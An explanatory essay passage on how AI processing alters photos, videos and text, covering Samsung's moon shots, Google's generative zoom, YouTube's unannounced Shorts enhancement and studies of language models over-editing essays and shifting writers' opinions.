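The test shows that some of the detail in these pictures comes from the AI model's training. One Hackaday reader objected that blurring a picture doesn't remove information. A blur spreads each point of light over its neighbours, and software can partly reverse this if it can work out how the light spread. Another reader replied that ibreakphotos had shrunk the picture first, which does remove information. The moon is about 3,470 kilometres across, so each pixel in a picture 170 pixels wide covers at least 20 kilometres, and anything much smaller than that is averaged away.

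Merging frames can't explain the craters either, because a permanently blurred picture is just as blurred in every frame, as a reader of MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* noted. In the most convincing variation, ibreakphotos turned areas of the moon pure white. The phone filled them with moon-like texture, although a white patch contains nothing to sharpen.

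The test doesn't show how much of an ordinary moon photograph the software invents, because the lens can capture more detail from the real moon than from a blurred picture on a screen. 9to5Google reports that the result is a blurry mess with Scene Optimizer off, but it also cites a 2021 Input Mag test that concluded the phone really was capturing the moon, with a great deal of help from AI.

The test also doesn't settle whether the phone stores a picture of the moon. HotHardware thought the result pointed to an overlay, because software that enhanced real detail would have improved both moons. But the result also fits Samsung's account, in which the software has to recognise a moon before enhancing it. The software may have failed to recognise the half moon, or it may handle only one moon per photograph. Several Hackaday readers argued that the distinction hardly matters, because the craters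 came from other people's photographs whether the phone stored one picture or used a model trained on many.

The invented detail is often accurate even though the phone's sensor never recorded it. The same side of the moon always faces the Earth, so craters learned from other photographs appear in the right places. Problems would arise when something unusual is in the picture, and one Hackaday reader suggested photographing the moon as the International Space Station crossed it. Pixel Envy's *Moon Zoom Questions* calls the moon pictures untruthful but not very consequential, and expresses more concern about software that treats other subjects the same way.

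Samsung promised to reduce confusion between photographing the real moon and photographing an image of it. This would make it harder to test the phone by photographing a picture of the moon on a computer screen, but it wouldn't necessarily change how the phone processes photographs of the real moon.

### "Every photo is processed"

Allison Johnson partly defended Samsung in *Samsung's Moon photos are fake*. She wrote that every digital photograph depends on guesses, starting with the two colours each pixel doesn't measure. Phones also brighten faces and make food more colourful, and most people like the results. She agreed that Samsung had gone further by adding detail that couldn't have come from the picture on the screen, but she thought an educated guess about one unchanging object was a small step for phone photography.

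Her argument is right about processing in general, but it leaves out how much the sensor contributes. A phone can estimate a missing colour value from measurements of neighbouring pixels, but when it draws a crater on a white patch, its only evidence is that the patch is part of the moon.

Other makers had already enhanced the moon in similar ways. In 2019 a user of the Chinese site Weibo got a Huawei P30 Pro to turn a blurry blob into a clear moon, according to PhoneArena. According to PetaPixel, Xiaomi and Vivo put their moon enhancement in a separate "Supermoon" mode, so customers had to choose it.

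Johnson believed that, except in moon photos, Samsung's software used only the data the camera captured and would never add windows to a building. PetaPixel describes a picture that casts some doubt on this. Another Reddit user had zoomed in on a distant building and found shapes like Korean or Chinese characters where the windows should have been. The picture is weak evidence because nobody established which settings were on, but later generative zooms made similar mistakes.

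### How generative zoom differs from merging

Phones need software to zoom a long way because they have no room for long lenses. According to *F2IDiff* (2025), phone optics reach 10x at most. Google's Pixel 10 Pro has a 48-megapixel sensor behind a 5x lens. At 100x, the phone uses only a twentieth of the frame's width and a twentieth of its height, or about 120,000 pixels. To fill a 12-megapixel photograph, the software has to produce 100 pixels for each one the sensor measured.

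Merging several frames can supply a little of the missing detail because the photographer's hand trembles slightly, which shifts the camera between frames. Google's older Super Res Zoom relies on this and reaches 30x on recent phones.

Beyond that, Google uses a diffusion model, the kind of generative model behind many AI image generators. Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) explains that engineers add more and more random noise to photographs during training, and the model learns to reverse the process. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and produce a new picture, or start from a small, noisy crop and produce a sharp version of it.

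The model uses the crop as a cue. If the crop contains a brown smudge with four legs, the model adds fur, ears and eyes, because those usually accompany such smudges in photographs. Many different deer would make the same smudge from that distance, and the model draws one that fits. Merging doesn't involve this choice because it only combines what the sensor recorded.

Android Authority made eight enlargements of a small, blurry picture of a face with a diffusion model, using the same settings each time. The results showed eight slightly different people, with different eyes, eyebrows and hairlines. The model wasn't Google's, but the experiment shows that one blurred face can produce several different sharp ones. Phone camera engineers know about the problem. *F2IDiff* reports that the best one-step diffusion methods invent too much detail on real photographs, and it favors more restrained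 enhancement.

### Google's Pixel zoom

Google introduced generative zoom, then called Pro Res Zoom, on the Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL in August 2025. Johnson reported in *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera* that it works above 30x and up to 100x. A diffusion model runs on the phone after the owner takes the photograph. Early versions took about a minute, and Google's engineers cut this to four or five seconds.

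Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* openly explains that the feature uses the few shapes and colours available and then "fills in the rest of the missing information". The phone saves the original next to the enhanced picture and labels the enhanced one as edited with AI in its Content Credentials, signed data attached to the file. If the software detects a person, it leaves that person alone and enhances everything else. The eight faces show why this precaution is sensible, but it works only if the software recognises a small, blurred figure as a person.

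Google recommended the zoom for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks, and told Android Authority that wildlife was best photographed at 30x to 60x. This is probably because fur is harder to generate convincingly than brick. Early results varied. In one Android Authority test, a stain on a Phoenix hotel kept its shape and colour after processing. Another of its articles compared a 100x picture of an airliner to a young child's drawing, because the wings were too thin and one engine was detached from its wing.

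The Tom's Guide article *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* compared a phone's moon picture with one from a smart telescope that cost more than $2,000. Many of the craters looked convincing, but some were inaccurate. For judging how far to trust a phone's photograph of the real moon, this is a better test than a blurred screen, because it checks the phone's output against a good record of the same object.

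In March 2026 Google shortened the name to Pro Zoom without changing how it worked, according to TechRepublic's *Google Simplifies Pixel 10 Pro's 100x Zoom Branding With New Name* (2026). That August it extended the range to 120x on the Pixel 11 Pro and Pro XL. Google's *The Pixel 11 series* (2026) announced a larger telephoto sensor that is 30% more sensitive to light, which gives the model more light to work with. But at 120x the zoom uses only about 83,000 pixels of a 48-megapixel sensor.

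In *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, Bhutani (2026) describes a week of using the phone in Delhi. In daylight, the zoom made the lettering on a distant building readable and brought out a floral carving on a 500-year-old step well. Bhutani could imagine using it just to spot details he would otherwise miss. But it also drew a faint pattern on the building's window panes that wasn't there when he walked up to them. In dim light, it turned the text on a drinks can and a road sign into gibberish.

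The window panes are a more serious problem than the gibberish, which nobody will rely on. Bhutani could find the error only by walking over to look, and people mostly use a 120x zoom when they can't do that.

Soon after the Pixel 11 Pro went on sale, there was a partial lunar eclipse, and owners posted pictures of it online. Kellen (2026), in *Pixel 11 Pro Owners Are Roasting Its AI Pro Zoom Feature*, writes that many believed they had the best camera available and didn't know that generative AI had rebuilt their photographs. Other members of a Reddit forum for Pixel owners mocked them for days. One person posted the picture from before the AI step next to the finished one, which made the change obvious. The saved original was useful mainly to someone who already knew what it was for.

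Johnson says this zoom starts automatically beyond 30x, but Simons and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Samsung could follow Pixel's Pro Zoom with new AI-powered Zoom enhancer*, say owners have to enable it in the camera app before taking a picture. If owners do have to enable it, the eclipse pictures suggest that some did so without understanding what it did.

Simons and AssembleDebug also found an unfinished tool, Zoom enhancer, in a test version of Samsung's software in November 2026. It would send pictures from the phone's gallery to Samsung's servers for processing. Owners would have to agree to this first and could turn the tool off, though some of the code suggests the gallery would recommend it for suitable photographs. Samsung may never release it. The tool's description includes a warning that "AI-generated details may differ from the actual scene", which is much plainer than anything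 in Samsung's 2023 account of its moon pictures. Samsung already offers a generative tool called Remaster, which improves pictures taken at 30x zoom or more.

### Recovering the picture from before the AI step

Google's phones keep two whole pictures, but Masud and colleagues, from Samsung's AI centre in Toronto and the University of Toronto, propose keeping one picture and a compact recipe for undoing the generative step. Besides the licence plate on which R and M became A and N, they show generative software changing "GQB" to "608", "mail" to "mall" in a line of distant text, and a person's eyes from brown to green.

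Masud and colleagues use the brief period when the phone holds the picture both before and after the generative step. During that time, the phone tunes a small neural network, already trained on many such pairs, to predict the difference between these two versions at each pixel. The phone saves the network in the photograph's file, where it takes up 180 kilobytes. Later, anyone with the file can run the finished photograph through the network and subtract the predicted difference. The network was trained only to minimise error, with no reward for realistic-looking detail, so it shouldn't invent details of its own.

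They measured accuracy with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). For a picture with brightness values from 0 to 255, it is

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / E)

where E is the typical error in a pixel's value. A higher PSNR means a smaller error. At 30 dB the typical error is about 8 levels out of 255, and at 40 dB it is about 2.6. The table compares their method with a much larger network that had to work backwards from the finished picture alone. The errors in brackets are approximate conversions.

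| Type of processing | With the 180 KB of stored data | From the finished picture alone |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom, ordinary scenes | 32.96 dB (5.7 levels) | 32.25 dB (6.2 levels) |
| Zoom, text | 31.26 dB (7.0 levels) | 27.22 dB (11 levels) |
| Brightening of dark scenes | 36.34 dB (3.9 levels) | 23.04 dB (18 levels) |

The stored data hardly helped with ordinary scenes. It helped far more with dark scenes, because a brightened picture gives little clue to how dark the original was. It also helped with text, where originals with different amounts of blur can produce the same sharp result.

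These averages don't measure whether the method restores a particular letter, since one wrong character occupies very few pixels. Masud and colleagues show examples of correctly restored text, but they chose those examples by hand. They ran everything on a desktop graphics processor, where adjusting the network took about three seconds per photograph, and did not test it on a phone. They used public image collections because manufacturers' intermediate pictures are hard to obtain. In the test on ordinary scenes, the "original" was itself the output of an enlarging network, though one trained without a reward for realism.

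The method can't help with existing photographs, because it needs the earlier picture at the moment of capture. Unlike Google's approach, it stores the data in the photograph's file, so a recipient who gets the file intact could check a licence plate without asking the sender for the original.

### What the makers call a photograph

Samsung executive Patrick Chomet brought up the moon dispute in a January 2024 interview with TechRadar and defended the company's pictures by arguing that there is no such thing as a real picture, because a sensor can only reproduce what is in front of it. He is right that people wouldn't want to look at an unprocessed version. But a car has only one registration number, which anybody standing next to it can read, so a picture that shows a different number is wrong however the camera works. The warning in Samsung's unreleased zoom tool also refers to an "actual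 scene", which implies that there is something to compare the picture with.

Isaac Reynolds, who manages Google's Pixel camera, told Johnson that its zoom feature "is tuned very carefully to just be a picture" and changes nothing about what people expect from a camera. Yet Google's *Inside Pixel 10 Pro's 100x AI-Powered Pro Zoom Camera* describes the zoom as no longer just enhancing photos but "intelligently creating them". That description fits Bhutani's window panes better than Reynolds's does, though the owners who posted eclipse pictures evidently expected something closer to what Reynolds described.

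In a Wired interview quoted in Gadget Hacks' *Google Pixel 10 Pro's 100x Zoom*, Reynolds also called phone pictures memories. That is a reasonable defence of brightening a face that the photographer saw clearly, but it works less well at 100x, where the photographer couldn't see the deer's fur and so has no memory of it for the picture to match. The novelist John Scalzi, quoted in Six Colors' *When your camera's zoom is an AI illustration* (2025), thinks the result isn't a photo at all, even when it looks good.

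Apple's definition is the most demanding of the three. Jon McCormack, who leads its camera software, told The Verge in September 2024 that a photograph is a personal celebration of something that really happened. By that standard, ibreakphotos's sharp moon is not a photograph of the moon, since the only thing in front of the camera was a computer screen. The picture of the deer qualifies as a photograph because the deer was there, and merged frames qualify too. But so does the picture of the car with the altered plate, since somebody did photograph that car. The definition requires the event to be real but doesn't specify how many of the details must be. That may be enough for a family snapshot, but a driver fined because of such a picture needs to know which letters the camera recorded.

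## Video altered by the platform after upload

A phone's owner can look at a processed photograph before sharing it. In the summer of 2025, YouTube began processing some Shorts, its brief vertical videos, after people had published them, without telling their creators or viewers.

### What viewers and musicians noticed

On 27 June 2025, a Reddit user published a post titled "YouTube Shorts are almost certainly being AI upscaled". Upscaling software increases the number of pixels in a picture by estimating the new ones. The post compared screenshots of one video at different resolutions, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025). Other viewers complained that the pictures were smeary and resembled oil paintings, or that they seemed to have something like a beauty filter.

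A YouTube creator known as Mr. Bravo, who gives his videos a 1980s look by running them through a video recorder, complained in July that they now looked "completely different to what was originally uploaded" (The Atlantic, *YouTube’s Sneaky AI ‘Experiment’*, 2025). Denoising software cannot distinguish deliberate grain from unwanted grain.

Two musicians brought the problem to a much larger audience. Rick Beato, who has more than five million subscribers, noticed that a clip of his interview with the Pearl Jam guitarist Mike McCready looked as if it had been filtered, according to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning*. His friend Rhett Shull then checked a Short he had posted on both YouTube and Instagram. In a mid-August video, Shull pointed out differences in his guitar strings, the logo and creases on his shirt, and his hair. "The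 more you look at it, the more it starts to step out," he said, as quoted in Windows Central's *It just looks wrong*.

Instagram also compresses videos, so its copy was an imperfect control. But Shull knew what his own shirt and guitar looked like, so he could tell which copy was wrong. He also found the effect on bigger channels, including the comedians Rhett & Link's, and said he would have assumed they had made their clip with AI if he had come across it while scrolling.

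Heavy denoising and sharpening can produce much of this look, and they also give many phone photographs their plastic-looking skin. Ears also seemed to change shape in some clips, which could happen if the software estimated the detail slightly differently in each frame. Boing Boing (2025) raised the possibility that YouTube was repeating processing that uploaders had already applied, which is plausible because phones usually sharpen and denoise video as they record it.

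### "No GenAI, no upscaling"

On 20 August, nearly eight weeks after the Reddit post, an X user asked Rene Ritchie, YouTube's creator liaison, whether the company was upscaling Shorts with AI. Ritchie replied, "No GenAI, no upscaling." He said YouTube was running an experiment on selected Shorts, using "traditional machine learning technology" to unblur them, remove noise and improve clarity, much as a modern smartphone does when recording video. A YouTube spokesperson, Allison Toh, told The Atlantic much the same but did not explain the purpose of the experiment, and the magazine could not establish whether every viewer saw the altered versions.

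Machine learning is software that learns from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Samuel Woolley, who holds a chair in disinformation studies at the University of Pittsburgh, told the BBC that it is a branch of AI. He thought YouTube had chosen the term to obscure its use of AI. Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025) quotes a later post in which Ritchie wrote that "GenAI" typically refers to relatively new technologies such as transformers and large language models. That definition leaves out diffusion models, such as the one behind the zoom Google introduced on Pixel phones the same month.

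The Atlantic suggested that YouTube might be sharpening Shorts with a diffusion model, which would explain why they looked AI-generated. Their appearance is weak evidence, since iPhone XS owners had also suspected a hidden filter that wasn't there.

Ritchie's denial of upscaling could also be literally true, since software can replace a blurred edge with a crisp one without changing the number of pixels. How much detail it adds that was not in the original depends largely on how engineers trained it, which YouTube's statements did not address. If Ritchie's account is right, no model generated new scenes, but few of the complaints had alleged that. Creators objected that YouTube had changed their work without asking, and that objection applies whatever kind of software it used.

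### Where the comparison with a phone fails

YouTube had reasons to think the processing was harmless. As Tubefilter points out, it already makes several compressed versions of every upload so that videos play on slow connections. Viewers therefore never see exactly the file that a creator sent. Many people film Shorts quickly on phones in bad light, and Social Media Today thought the change could make clips by non-experts look cleaner. Koskie (2025), in *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, considers the processing probably within the platform's legal rights. He also cites a study of 7.6 million Flickr photographs in which filtered pictures were more likely to attract views, although the people who posted those pictures had chosen the filters themselves.

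The main weakness in the comparison with phones, as TechRadar points out, is that a phone processes a picture before its owner sees it, whereas YouTube altered videos that their creators had already checked and approved. Someone who dislikes what a phone did to a clip can film it again or not post it. Shull couldn't do either, because he didn't know anything had changed.

Woolley argued that phone owners can decide which features to turn on. This overstates their control, since they can't switch off much of what a camera does and often don't know about the rest. Even so, unlike viewers of a Short, they chose the phone and can usually compare the result with the real scene. Creators who replied to Ritchie asked for the processing to be off unless they requested it, according to Digital Camera World, and one objected to a platform imposing its idea of what looks good.

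The other difference is the effect on the creator's reputation. Someone whose phone smooths their skin may be annoyed with the manufacturer, but when YouTube does it to a creator, viewers blame the creator, because the video appears under the creator's name with no sign that anyone else has altered it. Shull feared people would think he was using AI, had posted a deepfake or was "cutting corners somehow".

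YouTube already required creators to disclose realistic content that they had meaningfully altered or generated, including altered footage of real events, as it explains in *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*. Sharpening alone would probably not have required disclosure, but heise online's *YouTube videos secretly enhanced with AI* contrasted the rule with YouTube's own unannounced edits. Creators understandably resented the difference. At the same time, the company was trying to stop paying for "inauthentic content" and encouraging people to make Shorts with its new generative tools.

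It has since become riskier for creators if their videos look AI-generated. By June 2026 YouTube had closed 16 channels with a total of 4.7 billion views and was testing viewer surveys to identify "AI slop", meaning mass-produced, low-quality AI material. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that creators who don't show their faces said the crackdown was hurting them too. The following month YouTube tightened its rules on advertising income for AI slop, according to Pal (2026) in *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps*. If viewers' impressions affect what a channel earns, software that makes real footage look generated could cost its creator money, though such a loss has not been documented.

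Koskie suggests that a company might prefer not to disclose its use of AI because, in the research he describes, people who do so lose some trust, though they lose more if others find out first. Others found out about YouTube's use of AI before the company disclosed it, and creators who had not used AI also came under suspicion.

### The Will Smith concert video

In August 2025 the actor and rapper Will Smith posted a minute-long video from his European tour to Instagram and YouTube Shorts. People in the crowd had strange faces and carried signs with garbled lettering, and viewers accused him of inventing fans to make the tour look popular. The blogger Andy Baio investigated and found that "virtually all of the commenters" on YouTube, Reddit and X believed the accusation, according to Boing Boing.

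The fans were real, and they included Patric and Géraldine from Switzerland, whose sign said that one of Smith's songs had helped one of them survive cancer, according to Digital Camera World's *Will Smith allegedly used AI in concert footage*. Baio found a normal-looking photograph of one of the crowds, taken at the Paléo Festival in Nyon, which Smith had posted a few weeks earlier. PetaPixel's *Will Smith Used AI to Animate Concert Photos With Nightmarish Results* (2025) notes that the British dates had sold out, so Smith had little reason to fake an audience.

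Baio concluded that two separate processes had distorted the pictures. Smith's team had used an image-to-video model to animate professional photographs of the audience. YouTube had then processed the finished Short, "making everything look so much worse". He compared the YouTube and Instagram versions and found the Instagram version noticeably better throughout, although some of the crowd clips still had problems.

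Some people gave YouTube a larger share of the blame. Dan (2025), in *Will Smith’s concert crowds are real, but AI is blurring the lines*, a repost of Baio's analysis with comments, attributes the generated look to YouTube. It points to background faces that were out of focus on Instagram but had uncanny detail on YouTube. Those faces are good evidence that YouTube's processing made the video look worse. But Vice described glossy faces, mangled text on banners and unnatural movements in the *Instagram* video, which YouTube's software never touched, so the team's own AI clips must have caused at least those faults. Nobody appears to have measured how much each contributed.

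Shull had used no AI, but Smith's team had used it on pictures of people who were really there. Viewers on YouTube could not tell the team's changes from the platform's, and both had produced the signs that made people suspicious. Viewers were right that software had altered the crowd, but the people in it were real.

### TikTok's face filter in 2021

TikTok altered people's appearance without asking before YouTube did. In 2021 Tori Dawn, a TikTok user, noticed that their jaw looked wrong in videos they recorded in the app with no filter on. Inverse's *TikTok was altering people's faces without asking* describes how the jaw went back to its normal shape when Dawn covered most of their face with a hand. The software presumably had to recognise a face before reshaping it, so hiding the face switched the effect off. Dawn could spot the change because they knew the shape of their own jaw.

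When others repeated the test, some saw no change and some saw their faces altered. One user quoted by Dazed said, "I don't know how to turn this off." Koskie writes that the problem affected some Android users. The problem seemingly stopped two days after MIT Technology Review asked TikTok about it. TikTok acknowledged an issue but did not explain the cause, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a bug, an experiment or a feature switched on by mistake.

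Users could not turn the filter off, but they could see it on the screen before posting. In 2023 another TikTok user complained about automatic retouching but found a way to remove it in the app's settings, as PetaPixel's *TikToker Notices Something Strange About Her Face in the App’s Camera* (2023) reports. YouTube's creators could not preview the changes to their videos, and at first they had no setting to turn them off.

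### The opt-out and automatic upscaling

On 26 August 2025, six days after confirming the experiment, Ritchie wrote that YouTube was working on an opt-out. He defended the project in the same post, saying there was "a lot of good stuff coming in that pipeline".

Two months later, in *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens*, published on 29 October, YouTube said it would use AI to upscale low-resolution videos to high definition automatically. It hoped eventually to reach 4K, the resolution of most large televisions. The feature, which YouTube calls super resolution, initially covered videos uploaded at 240p to 720p (240 to 720 rows of pixels), according to The Hans India's *YouTube Introduces Option to Disable AI Upscaling for Low-Resolution Videos*. An old 240p clip looks poor on a large television, and most major television brands have had their own AI upscaling for years,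 so many viewers were probably already watching upscaled pictures.

YouTube handled super resolution much better than it handled the Shorts experiment. It announced the feature, promised to keep the original files and let creators opt out. It also labels the upscaled versions in the player's quality menu, where viewers can choose the original resolution.

By December 2025 YouTube had also made its other enhancements official, and Manual do Usuário's *How to disable AI “improvements” in YouTube videos* explained how to turn them off. YouTube's help page, *Video & audio quality enhancements*, says that it may automatically adjust a video's brightness, colour, clarity, sharpness and sound. Creators can opt out by unticking one box for pictures and another for audio. YouTube does not seem to have announced any change to this arrangement by early December 2026.

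The boxes are in the advanced settings of YouTube Studio, the site where creators manage their channels, and appear only in the computer version. Someone who films, edits and uploads Shorts on a phone could therefore use YouTube for years without seeing them. YouTube's public log of updates for creators, *Creator updates*, lists changes as minor as moving the Remix button to another menu, but it has no entry for the enhancement settings or super resolution between July 2025 and the spring of 2026. The experiments on defaults suggest that most people would leave the boxes ticked even if they saw them.

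Creators who leave a box ticked also accept enhancements that YouTube adds later. Between January and May 2026, YouTube added Voice boost, which reduces background sound to make speech easier to hear, to the audio enhancements on its help page. This is useful for an interview, but less so for a musician whose background sound is the music. Viewers can turn Voice boost off in the player, but YouTube's promise that they can always return to the original applies only to super resolution. Its help page lists no equivalent switch for viewers to turn off sharpening or colour changes.

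YouTube warns that if a creator disables enhancements, the channel's viewers may lose the option to use features such as super resolution or Stable volume, which evens out loud and quiet passages. A creator who wants to protect the look of a video may therefore take a useful control away from someone watching on a large screen. The setting applies only to future uploads, so changing it does not affect the Shorts that Shull and Mr. Bravo complained about.

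## Grammar checkers and AI rewriting

YouTube's creators could not see the platform's changes to their videos until the public could. People who use writing software can see the changed text before they send it, and they have usually asked for help. But the software has gone from marking doubtful commas to replacing whole paragraphs, which people may only skim even if they would check a comma carefully.

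### From marking errors to writing paragraphs

Early grammar programs gave advice. By about 1980, Bell Labs had software that commented on a writer's style. Office 95 drew a red line under suspect spelling, and Word 97 added a green one for suspect grammar. Grammarly, founded in 2009, later brought the same idea to web browsers, where it could check almost anything a person typed online. The writer sees a mark and a proposed fix, and decides on each one separately.

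Google moved from correcting words to supplying them. Its Smart Reply feature, from 2015, offers a few short answers to an incoming email. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports that Smart Reply accounted for 12% of Gmail messages by 2017, though Google's announcement that year gave that figure only for replies sent from its Inbox app on phones. Smart Compose, which Google announced for Gmail in May 2018, predicts the next few words while someone types, shows them in grey and inserts them if the writer presses Tab.

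Rewriting tools spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. During 2023 Google added "Help me write" to Gmail, Grammarly added a generative assistant, and Microsoft began selling Copilot, which drafts and rewrites text in Word and Outlook. Apple followed in October 2024 with Writing Tools, which can proofread or rewrite selected text in most apps on its newer devices.

Suggestions tend to be on by default. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) notes that Chrome and Edge had autocomplete on by default. These settings vary by country and type of account, and companies change them often. Rewriting tools usually wait for a request. Since January 2025, Apple has turned on the group of features that includes Writing Tools by default, but Writing Tools only rewrites a passage when someone selects it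 and asks. The rewritten passage then becomes the more important default, because the writer sends it unless they change it.

### Why models correct too much

Researchers who build grammar software distinguish minimal correction, which fixes grammar, spelling and punctuation but keeps the writer's phrasing, from fluency correction, which also replaces wording that sounds awkward. Given "Yesterday I have went to the market for buy fish", a minimal correction is "Yesterday I went to the market to buy fish", while a fluency correction might be "I picked up some fish at the market yesterday".

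Language models asked for the first job tend to do the second. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) treats this as a fault, partly because the field's usual score penalises it. The score, F₀.₅, combines precision (P), the share of the program's changes that were right, with recall (R), the share of the real errors that it fixed:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

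Suppose a text has ten errors. A cautious program that makes five changes, all correct, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F0.5 score of 0.83. An eager program that fixes all ten errors but also makes ten needless changes has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and scores 0.56. The score therefore favors caution, as Microsoft did when it designed AutoCorrect.

The paper's remedy is to have one model correct the same text several times and keep only the changes that enough versions share. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) suggests that models overcorrect partly because typical instructions state a goal without saying which edits are allowed. Its researchers also sent texts to the model in batches to save time and money, which unexpectedly produced better minimal corrections.

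### What three models did to 86 essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested what such editing does to a writer's meaning. The researchers used essays for or against self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it, so the researchers knew how the students had used the advice. The researchers gave the first drafts and the expert's comments to OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, Google's gemini-2.5-flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, and tested each model with five kinds of instruction.

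| Instruction | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Finish the essay from its first paragraph |
| Expansion | Develop the ideas in more detail |

The researchers measured changes in vocabulary with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. It usually ranges from 0, when the texts use the same words equally often, to 1, when they share no words. Changing "perks outweigh cons" to "benefits outweigh drawbacks" would score two thirds, because two of the three words are new. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by Claude Haiku, the lightest editor of the three, averaged 0.476, and many by gpt-5-mini scored above 0.7. Under the "minimal" instruction, the three models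 averaged between 0.57 and 0.62. They also used 31–56% fewer pronouns and 40–87% more adjectives, which made personal essays sound impersonal.

The edits sometimes changed the meaning. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, under the grammar instruction, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reversed the comparison and turned a reason to wait into a reason to go ahead. The model kept the conclusion that America was not ready, but dropped "perhaps" and added a condition about introducing the cars efficiently. The reason now contradicts the conclusion, and a teacher would blame the student. The original clause was grammatical. The model may have looked for more formal synonyms for "perks" and "cons" and put them in the wrong order.

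In another essay, a student described how friends of a roommate had swerved into a tree on a slippery road. The student mentioned alcohol only as one of many things that affect drivers. gpt-5-mini's general revision made the road icy and listed "impaired driving judgment" among the causes of the crash. Both details are invented, like the letters on the licence plate, but the second is an accusation against a real person in the student's own voice. The same model's grammar revision was much milder, but it changed the student's statement that self-driving cars would be electric into an "if" clause and added a closing sentence.

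Vocabulary scores can't detect a reversal of meaning, because "perks outweigh cons" and "cons outweigh perks" contain the same words and so have a divergence of zero. The researchers therefore also used a neural network to convert each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measured how far each revision moved from its draft. The students' revisions moved short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved long distances in roughly the same direction, into a region that none of the students' essays occupied.

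Grammar edits also shifted the essays, but much less than the "minimal" instruction did. On one embedding, without the expert's comments, the shifts were 0.039 for Google's model and 0.051 for OpenAI's, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal" instruction. Despite its name, that instruction asked only for a rewrite of similar length, so its results are weak evidence of what happens when someone asks for light editing. On a second embedding, including the expert's comments roughly tripled the effect of the grammar instruction. Those comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they invited changes of content that a person clicking "fix grammar" would not have requested.

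Embedding distance is also only a proxy for meaning. Reversing one clause barely changes the embedding of a whole essay, so a small average shift can hide a serious error. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed an author's conclusion, but they support this with examples, not a count. The students also changed their own meaning when they revised. The one who wrote about the crash began with a balanced essay and, after reading the comments, argued firmly against self-driving cars and added a point about lost jobs. The real difference between the two kinds of revision is that authors are entitled to change their own meaning.

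The three models were small and inexpensive, and more capable models may edit more faithfully. The paper also labels the Claude model as version 3.5 in some places and 4.5 in another. Still, it shows that a widely available model asked to correct grammar could reverse a writer's point, with no sign in the result that it had done so.

### People who write with a chatbot

The same paper reports a trial with 100 native English speakers in the United States, who wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with access to gpt-4o-mini, which they could use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 generated little or no text with it, including 12 who didn't use it to write at all. These 28 people's essays resembled those of the people who wrote alone. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

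The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy chatbot users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so a share of 40% would become about 68%. Another model, GPT-4o, classified which side each essay took. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, yet were just as satisfied with them. The researchers did not assign anyone to be a heavy user. People with no strong view about money may have been more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, which could explain part of the gap.

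To see whether professionals are more careful, Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 AI-written reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference with the same number of human reviews of the same papers. The AI reviews commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility, and their average score was 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews. The abstract describes this difference as a full point, but it is 0.3 points.

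*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments with full-sized models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o). In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with each of three political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about it. A model then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph. Participants could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, then chose whether they would rather use it or their own paragraph. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

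The writers edited the AI's version only 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Just over half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. On scales of 0 to 100, readers of the AI versions rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident, and rated the writing 9.5 points clearer. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

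This result seems opposite to the neutral essays about money because the tasks differed. Röttger and colleagues gave the model an opinion to express, and the model expressed it more strongly than the person who held it. Some of Abdulhai's participants asked the chatbot open questions about money and happiness, and it summarized both sides. In both cases the model's way of writing replaced some of the writer's position.

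Most writers said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. But when some writers in a second experiment were warned that it tends to, they edited no more than the others and accepted the AI's text just as often. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help either. Generating several versions and having a separately trained model pick the one closest to the writer's own stance cut the exaggeration by 55%. But writers then preferred the AI's version 49% of the time, compared with 59% without the selection, because the chosen versions also sounded less clear and confident. A company that sells writing software therefore has little commercial reason to use the more faithful method. Someone writing to an employer would have more at stake than the writers in the experiment and might check more carefully.

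### Suggestions that steer style and opinion

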